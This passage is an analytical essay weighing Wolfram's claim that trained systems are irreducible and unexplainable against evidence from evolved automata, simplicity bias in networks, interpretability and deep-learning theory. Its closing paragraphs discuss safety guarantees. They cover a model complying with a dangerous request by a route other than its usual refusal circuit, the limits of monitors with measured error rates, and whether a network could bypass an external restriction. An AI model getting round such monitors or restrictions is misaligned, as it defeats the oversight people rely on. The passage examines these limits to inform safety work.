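Wolfram's argument applies only when the goal is computationally simple. An organism has to live long enough or grow tall enough, and many different bodies could achieve this. On his account, evolution selects a complicated process only by a coarse summary of its result. The same is true of what he calls "human-like tasks" in machine learning, for which many slightly different programs would be acceptable. He does not expect training to succeed when the task is itself an irreducible computation, in which every step has to be right.

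His experiments with demanding goals support this. In December 2024 he scored automata by how many cells matched a picture of the letter A. Larger rule spaces gave somewhat better likenesses, but none was good. Mutation can also fail to reach a simple goal. When he asked for a pattern with an aspect ratio of exactly three, a suitable two-colour rule existed, but no sequence of acceptable single mutations led to it.

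The condition makes the argument more plausible but also harder to test. Without an independent measure of a goal's simplicity, one can explain any failure by saying the goal was not simple enough. Wolfram admits that there are not yet tools to determine which goals adaptive evolution can reach.

### From evolved rules to neural networks

Unlike these models, real networks learn by gradient descent, which relies on small changes in the weights having small, predictable effects. That is nearly the opposite of the effective randomness in Wolfram's argument. His point about many directions applies better to real networks, since a network with billions of weights has far more ways to improve than a rule with 52 mutations. But his point about irreducibility would need separate evidence from trained networks, and his pictures of complicated internal values are not enough.

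The computing writer Mike James has objected that irreducibility is unnecessary here, because optimisation plus enough variety already explains learning. As a criticism of Wolfram's account of search, this is largely right. The chances in the table above rest only on the assumptions of variety and a large number of neighbours, not on how hard the systems are to predict. But James's account, like Wolfram's, does not explain why a learner gives sensible answers to new examples, though it may explain why the learner fits its training examples.

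Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* that large networks routinely reach zero or nearly zero error on their training data. They can do so in an enormous number of ways, most of which would be useless on other data. The main puzzle is why training finds one of the few useful ones. Wolfram's rule arrays hardly address this, since their training examples already covered every meaningful input.

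Other evolved automata do generalise. In another part of *Emergent Models*, the researchers evolved a four-colour automaton's rule together with part of its starting row, using whole numbers up to 30 as training examples. On five tasks, including doubling a number and finding its remainder after division by 4, every run gave correct answers for all the test numbers up to 1,000. On multiplication, the automaton got fewer than 20% of the training examples and 10% of the test examples right. The researchers suggest the successes come from applying the same rule at every position and every step, which suits inputs of any size. This explanation relies on a design feature that favours certain solutions over others, and does not involve irreducibility.

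### A built-in preference for simple functions

Mingard and colleagues propose that neural networks have a more general bias toward simple functions. They find that a network with random weights computes a simple function far more often than a complicated one. Training then selects from the functions the network already tends to produce. If the data also follow a fairly simple pattern, the function that training finds is likely to be right on new inputs.

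They tested this on functions that take seven bits and return one. There are 2⁷ = 128 inputs, so a string of 128 zeros and ones specifies each function. The researchers measured a function's complexity, K, by how well a standard method could compress its string. A string of alternating zeros and ones compresses well and has a low K, while a string of coin flips has a high K. They trained networks on 64 of the inputs until the networks made no errors on them, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions agree with any given set of 64 training answers and differ only on the test inputs.

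To test whether the preference for simplicity caused the good results, they needed to weaken it without changing anything else about the network. They used networks of ten layers with 40 nodes each and the tanh activation function. With tanh, a wider spread of random starting weights makes complicated functions more likely. They compared a spread of 1 with a spread of 8, training from 1,000 random starting points.

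When the target function was simple, the networks with the narrow spread made far fewer errors on the test inputs. A third learner, which picked at random from all the functions that fitted the training data, did no better than chance. When the target was very complex, all the learners did badly, as expected if the advantage comes from a preference for simplicity.

Even the networks with the wide spread had a strong preference. The researchers estimate that the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average one. This was still too weak, because complicated functions are so much more numerous. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ. In the networks that generalised well, the probability of each individual function fell roughly as 2⁻ᴷ, so the two effects cancelled:

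2ᴷ functions × 2⁻ᴷ probability each = about the same total at every level of complexity

Suppose instead that the probability fell only as 2⁻ᴷᐟ². Together, functions of complexity 50 would then be about a million times as likely as functions of complexity 10. Even if the data followed a simple pattern, the function found would very likely be one of the many complicated ones that also fit.

Gradient descent plays a small part in this account. Mingard and colleagues predicted how complex the functions found by training would be, using only how often random weights produce functions of each complexity and how well those functions fit the data. The predictions closely matched the trained networks. This agrees with Wolfram's view that the details of the search matter little, but the reason is different. Most of the weight settings that fit the data compute simple functions, so many search methods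 will end up at one of them.

The evidence is weaker for realistic tasks. In an earlier version of the study, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), Mingard, Rees and colleagues trained similar networks on handwritten digits and on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Widening the spread of the starting weights again made the results worse, but the networks were too large for the full calculation. They also say that their account does not explain how networks learn useful features or why engineers' refinements help, and that much of the progress of models such as GPT-4 probably comes from preferences other than simplicity.

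### Rival or missing piece?

Biologists have found a similar pattern in how genes produce biological forms. According to the review *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (2026), some forms result from far more genetic sequences than others, and simulated populations discover these frequent forms orders of magnitude faster than rare ones. Selection can only act on forms that mutation produces, and mutation produces some of them much more often. For RNA, a molecule whose sequence determines how it folds, randomly chosen sequences accurately predict the distribution of properties in natural non-coding molecules.

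Wolfram's automata have the same property, although he does not use it to explain why learning works. A pattern that depends on only 18 entries of a rule grows from 6,561 rules, while one that depends on all 26 grows from a single rule, assuming that no other settings of the used entries give the same result. With three colours, each further entry that a pattern depends on makes a random rule a third as likely to produce it. Mingard and colleagues found the same kind of exponential bias in neural networks. This bias also helps explain why very long-lived patterns, which tend to depend on nearly every entry, are so hard to reach.

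Mingard and colleagues measure the complexity of what a network computes, as shown by its table of answers, whereas Wolfram is describing how the network arrives at those answers. A complicated process can produce a simple table, so his claim that trained systems work in complicated ways could be true even if the functions they learn are simple.

They do conflict over what makes learning succeed. For Wolfram, training draws on the richness of the computational universe. But the learner that chose with equal probability from all the functions that fitted the data had the greatest possible richness to draw on, and it learned nothing about new inputs. The networks with the wide spread of weights also generalised worse. They were in what physicists call a chaotic regime, where small differences in the input grow from layer to layer. Chaos is not the same as irreducibility, but it is one source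 of the unpredictable effects that Wolfram counts on. Variety may explain why a solution exists and why a search can find one that fits the data. Explaining why that solution also works on new cases requires a preference for the right kind of solution, which Wolfram's argument does not supply.

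## Must a trained system lack a mechanism that people can understand?

Wolfram claimed in 2024 that people cannot in general explain why trained systems work. In his view, a trained system "happens to work", and although anyone can trace its steps, there will be no human-level explanation of why they lead to the right answer. He compares such a system to a wall whose builder fits together stones found lying around instead of making bricks to a plan. The only explanation for the wall's pattern is which stones happened to be there.

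Wolfram concludes that engineers who insisted on understandable mechanisms would lose access to irreducible processes, and he thinks it unlikely that machine learning could then have had its successes. He also expects no general science of machine learning of the traditional, mathematical kind. The one "loophole" he allows is pockets of reducibility. Large systems already show some, such as smooth training curves, but he likens these to the brain waves that an EEG records and doubts that they reveal how a system processes information.

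His clearest evidence comes from rule arrays that compute the three-input functions behind rules 30 and 110. He engineered some of these arrays by writing the function as a formula, drawing the formula as a diagram, and laying the diagram out as an array. For rule 30, the formula is p Xor q Xor r Xor (q And r). A reader who has the diagram can follow the engineered array. The smallest possible arrays for the same functions and the arrays he evolved have no such visible structure. The engineered arrays are considerably larger than both.

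This comparison supports a weaker conclusion than Wolfram draws from it. All the arrays compute the same functions, so the readable ones are larger but no less capable. The smallest arrays also came from a logical solver rather than from training, which suggests that compactness alone can make a circuit unreadable. Training did not always give a messy result either. When Wolfram started from a uniform array, aimed for a given lifetime and always made the best available change, the array took a slow route that he himself calls "mechanical". His claim about lost power may still hold for tasks such as recognising a cat, for which nobody has written a readable program of any size, but arrays with three inputs cannot show that it does.

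### Not visible, not found, or not there

When Wolfram says that his arrays contain no identifiable mechanism, he could mean that none is visible in the pictures, that nobody has found one, or that none exists. The pictures show only that none is visible. Showing that nobody can find one would require a systematic search, and the essay reports none. Showing that none exists would require an argument that no shorter account is possible. Irreducibility might supply that argument, but Wolfram has not proved irreducibility for any trained system. It matters little for a small array, since a table with eight rows predicts everything that a rule 30 array will output. People can use the table to predict the output, but they still don't understand how the array produces it.

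Elementary rule 18 produces a pattern that looks random, and much of the randomness is real, but the pattern also has a structure that the eye misses. Crutchfield, Mitchell and Das explain in *The Evolutionary Design of Collective Computation in Cellular Automata* that every second cell is white across most of each row, while the cells between can have either colour. Blanking out these regions leaves only small defects where the alternation slips. The defects wander at random and vanish in pairs when they meet.

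### Evolved automata that people did explain

In the same work from the 1990s, Crutchfield and colleagues evolved automata and then worked out how they functioned. The automata had two colours, and each cell responded to itself and three neighbours on either side, so a rule had 128 entries. The cells formed a ring of 149. If more than half of them were black at the start, the whole ring had to turn black within 298 steps, and otherwise it had to turn white. This is hard because each cell responds only to nearby cells, while the correct colour depends on the whole ring. A genetic algorithm improved a population of 100 rules over 100 generations, and the researchers repeated the process 300 times.

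Every run ended in one of three strategies that the researchers could describe. In 11 runs, the best automata gave nearly the same answer for every starting row. In 280 runs, they turned the ring one colour unless the starting row contained a long enough block of the other colour, typically seven or eight cells, which then spread. In the remaining nine runs, the automata compared the sizes of whole regions using "particles", which are boundaries between regions that move at fixed speeds.

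In the best-studied of these automata, a boundary with black on its left and white on its right stays still. Where white is on the left and black is on the right, a checkerboard region opens up between them and grows by one cell per step in each direction. Suppose a white region of 30 cells borders a black region of 100. The left edge of the checkerboard crosses the white region in 30 steps and hits the stationary boundary at its far end. The collision produces a new particle that travels right at three cells per step. It starts 60 cells behind the checkerboard's right edge, gains two cells per step, and catches up after another 30 steps. The particle and the edge then vanish and leave solid black, so the smaller region is eliminated without any cell counting the size of either region.

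To test this explanation, the researchers used only the particles, their speeds and their collisions to predict how often six automata from one line of descent would be right:

| Generation in which the automaton arose | Actual accuracy | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 13 | 51.3% | 52.4% |
| 17 | 59.5% | 60.1% |
| 18 | 69.1% | 74.7% |
| 33 | 73.5% | 76.5% |
| 64 | 77.5% | 77.5% |

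They also intervened in the automata. When the checkerboard first appeared, in generation 8, changing the rule entries that sustain it made no difference to the score. By generation 17, the checkerboard had become part of the mechanism, and suppressing it cut accuracy from 59.5% to 54%.

The explanation also accounts for results outside the training conditions. On a longer ring, a block of seven black cells turns up by chance in almost any starting row, so the block-spreading strategy should fail. Two automata that used it fell from about 65% accuracy on 149 cells to about 50% on 999. The best-studied particle automaton fell only from 77.5% to 72.8%.

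The account leaves largely unexplained how the initial disorder settles into clear regions, and some of the wrong answers arise at that stage. Its predictions begin after the settling, and they take the mix of particles at that moment from the automaton itself. The task may also favour particles, because it requires cells to send information over long distances and every cell follows the same rule, whereas cells in a rule array can follow different rules. Still, these automata show that blind selection can produce an understandable mechanism. Wolfram asked in 1985 what higher-level descriptions of information processing in cellular automata are possible, and Crutchfield and colleagues present their work as the start of an answer.

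A description can be exact and still leave out most of the behaviour. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld found simplified versions of 240 of the 256 elementary rules. One was rule 146, which supplies the complicated behaviour in Wolfram's first rule arrays. If its cells are grouped in threes, and a group counts as black only when all three cells are black, three steps of rule 146 become one step of rule 128. Under rule 128 a cell stays black only if it and both its neighbours are black, so black blocks shrink steadily from their ends. This predicts what happens to large black blocks but ignores all finer detail. It also does not carry over directly to Wolfram's arrays, which mix rule 146 with rule 4. Israeli and Goldenfeld found no simplified version of the other 16 rules, including rule 30, and do not know whether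 they lacked computing power or whether there is a more fundamental reason.

### Patches of mechanism

Wolfram revised his picture in the Wolfram Institute's *What's Special about Life?*, published on 11 November 2025. He asked how selection for a purpose affects a system's internal workings. As in his earlier work on evolution, he applied point mutations to a cellular automaton's rule, but he set more exacting goals. In the main example, a four-colour pattern grown from one cell had to consist of three equal blocks of red, blue and yellow after 50 steps.

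One run achieved this exactly after about 4,000 mutations. Its early patterns were complicated, but the final one was almost entirely simple. Only a small fraction of runs reach a perfect solution within 10,000 mutations. Those that come close tend to show repeated motifs and parts that work mostly independently, alongside patches that still look irreducible. Wolfram uses the term "mechanoidal behavior" for this mix of local, recognisable mechanisms and overall complexity.

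To measure how complicated each pattern was, Wolfram compressed it, much as Mingard and colleagues compressed their functions, and recorded the size of the result. Evolved patterns mostly fell between the very simple and the very complicated ones that randomly chosen rules produce. During evolution, the compressed size rose to a peak and then fell as the automata reached a more orderly solution, while the average number of errors only went down.

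Patterns evolved for other goals stayed more complex. Those evolved to live for exactly 50 steps mostly "just work", for no obvious reason. When Wolfram asked for equal numbers of all four colours at step 50, one solution kept the colours equal at every step, while others reached equality at step 50 and then lost it. Changing a single cell typically ruined the result. He then added a few such disturbances to each round of evolution and kept a mutation only if it didn't worsen the result with or without them. The exact solutions this produced were commonly simple and barely changed when he disturbed them. When he allowed slightly inexact results, the solutions became complex again.

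Wolfram attributes these differences to how stringent a goal is and how long evolution has worked on it. He defines a goal's mutational complexity as the typical number of mutations that evolution needs to reach it. In practice, he measures this as the median number of steps needed to get within a chosen number of errors, such as 20. He expects a visible mechanism if evolution continues well past that number of steps, and "gratuitous complexity" left over from the search if it stops short.

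Wolfram's view has changed considerably since 2024. He now describes mechanoidal behavior as the norm in systems evolved for a purpose, though he claims only local patches of mechanism, not an overall explanation. His evidence has weaknesses. Compression measures regularity rather than mechanism, so a blank pattern scores best. The goal of three solid blocks also favors simplicity directly, because the blocks are the last row of the pattern he compresses. The lifetime goal is a closer comparison to a neural network, whose output is usually tiny compared with the activity inside it, and under that goal the complexity remained. However, a language model has to fit an enormous number of examples, which may be a far more stringent demand than any of these goals. Experiments on automata with a single rule cannot settle which consideration matters more, and Wolfram did not repeat them on rule arrays.

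### Circuits in real networks

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find the features and circuits inside trained networks. An early success came in 2023, when Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer adds two numbers a and b and keeps the remainder after division by 113. The network turns each number into waves, such as cos(2πka/113) and the matching sine, for a few values of k. It then combines the waves by the school formulas for the cosine and sine of a sum, and gives every possible answer c a score built from terms of the form

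cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

Each term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right remainder. With k = 1, an answer that is off by one still scores 0.998, but with k = 40 it scores −0.61, so adding several waves makes the right answer stand out. Nobody designed this method into the network, and the researchers could see it only when they rewrote the network's internal values as waves.

Researchers have so far explained language models much less completely. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a more readable approximation of its parts. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and then answered Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, it answered Sacramento. They said that they got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts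 they tried, and that even in those cases they had captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

That result looks like Wolfram's patches of mechanism amid overall complexity. But the method cannot detect everything, so the missing part could be mechanism that the researchers' tools do not yet pick up. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out that the field also lacks an agreed formal definition of a mechanistic description. Much of the field's work relies on assumptions that may fail in places, such as the assumption that a circuit sits in a particular part of the network.

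### Can there be a science of deep learning?

Simon and colleagues argue that a general theory is already emerging, contrary to forecasts like Wolfram's. They think the obstacle is complexity rather than opacity, because researchers can measure every weight and every step of training. The theory they expect, which they call learning mechanics, would use the mathematics of training to predict aggregate quantities, such as performance on new data.

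One of their examples concerns sharpness, the curvature of the loss in its most steeply curved direction. Near the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss with curvature λ, a step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance x from the bottom by 1 − ηλ. With η = 0.1 and λ = 19, the factor is −0.9, so each step overshoots but still ends closer to the bottom. With λ = 21, it is −1.1, and each step ends further away. The border is at λ = 2/η, which is 20 in this example. In experiments on real networks, sharpness rises during training until it reaches this border and then hovers there. The oscillations push the network towards flatter regions, which explains quite well why sharpness stops rising. Researchers cannot yet explain quantitatively why it rises in realistic networks. Another line of theory already lets engineers tune the learning rate on a small model and, with the right scaling,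 use it for a much larger one.

Wolfram could call all of these pockets of reducibility, and he expected regularities in the aggregate behaviour of large systems. Simon and colleagues concede that learning mechanics alone will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning, which they leave to interpretability. Neither side expects a general theory alone to explain how a particular model arrives at a particular answer. They disagree about how valuable the aggregate laws are, and the laws' practical uses count in favour of Simon and colleagues.

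Evidence of similarities between networks does not fit easily with Wolfram's image of training as building a wall from whatever stones lie around. Networks with different starting weights, designs and even kinds of data often develop similar internal representations, and the similarity grows as the networks get better. Image generators with different designs can produce almost identical pictures from the same random noise. If Wolfram's image were right, we would expect separate runs to differ as widely as his evolved arrays do. The apparent convergence depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity, and two networks with similar representations may still compute them by different steps. Even so, the findings suggest that the structure of the data shapes the inside of a network more than Wolfram's image implies.

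### What a guarantee requires

*Towards a Theory of Bugs* (July 2026) returns to the trade-off between power and predictability. Wolfram argues that if people could foresee everything a program will do, they would have no reason to run it. A program worth running therefore does things its author cannot foresee, some of which may be unwelcome. He applies this to neural networks without the qualification he made in November 2025, saying that "with overwhelming probability" training does not produce an understandable mechanism, and that irreducible behaviour may always appear. Testing gives limited protection. One of his examples, a Turing machine with only four internal states, correctly adds 1 to every number up to 62 but turns 63 into 72.

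It is possible to prove that a program's output will have a certain property without being able to predict the output itself. For example, one can prove that a sorting program always returns a sorted list without knowing what the list will be. Wolfram gives the example of a cellular automaton that turns a block of any width into one twice as wide. Its pattern looks complicated, and the time it takes to settle varies irregularly with the width of the block. Yet he can show that it always doubles the width. The right boundary never moves outwards, so the pattern cannot spread. Inside the boundary there are only two colours, which follow elementary rule 122. The boundary could stop moving inwards for good only if one of these colours died out, and under rule 122 that never happens. This argument covers every input but leaves most of the interior unexplained. Wolfram tested another automaton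 that looks just as complicated and found no errors up to a width of 100,000, but he has no such argument for it.

A guarantee that a system will never do one exactly defined thing therefore requires an argument that covers every route to that thing, but not a full explanation of the system. Identifying the circuit a language model normally uses to refuse a dangerous request is not enough, because the model might comply by another route. Exact definitions are also often missing. Nobody can define deception, for example, as precisely as "twice as wide". Wolfram's pessimism is most convincing for the broadest guarantee, that a system will never do anything unwelcome, because that would take something close to a full explanation, and nobody has one for any large network.

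Much practical safety work needs less than a full account of a mechanism. The block-spreading automata show that even a rough account can help people predict failures that tests under the original conditions would miss. Inspecting a system can also reveal that it meets its goal in an unintended way. When Wolfram asked for patterns that widen at a steady rate above about 0.741 cells per step, a glance at the picture showed that evolution had added a "hat" to the top of the pattern instead of giving it an evenly sloping edge.

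Engineers can use a monitor with a measured error rate to catch a known kind of failure, even if they cannot explain the network. Spanioli and David's tiny circuits are monitors of this kind. They may be accurate enough to help choose which outputs a person should check, but they are far too unreliable to be the only safeguard, and their measured accuracy holds only for inputs like those in the test. Engineers can also restrict the network from outside, such as by withholding a password, without understanding its internal mechanism, but someone must then show that the network cannot bypass the restriction.
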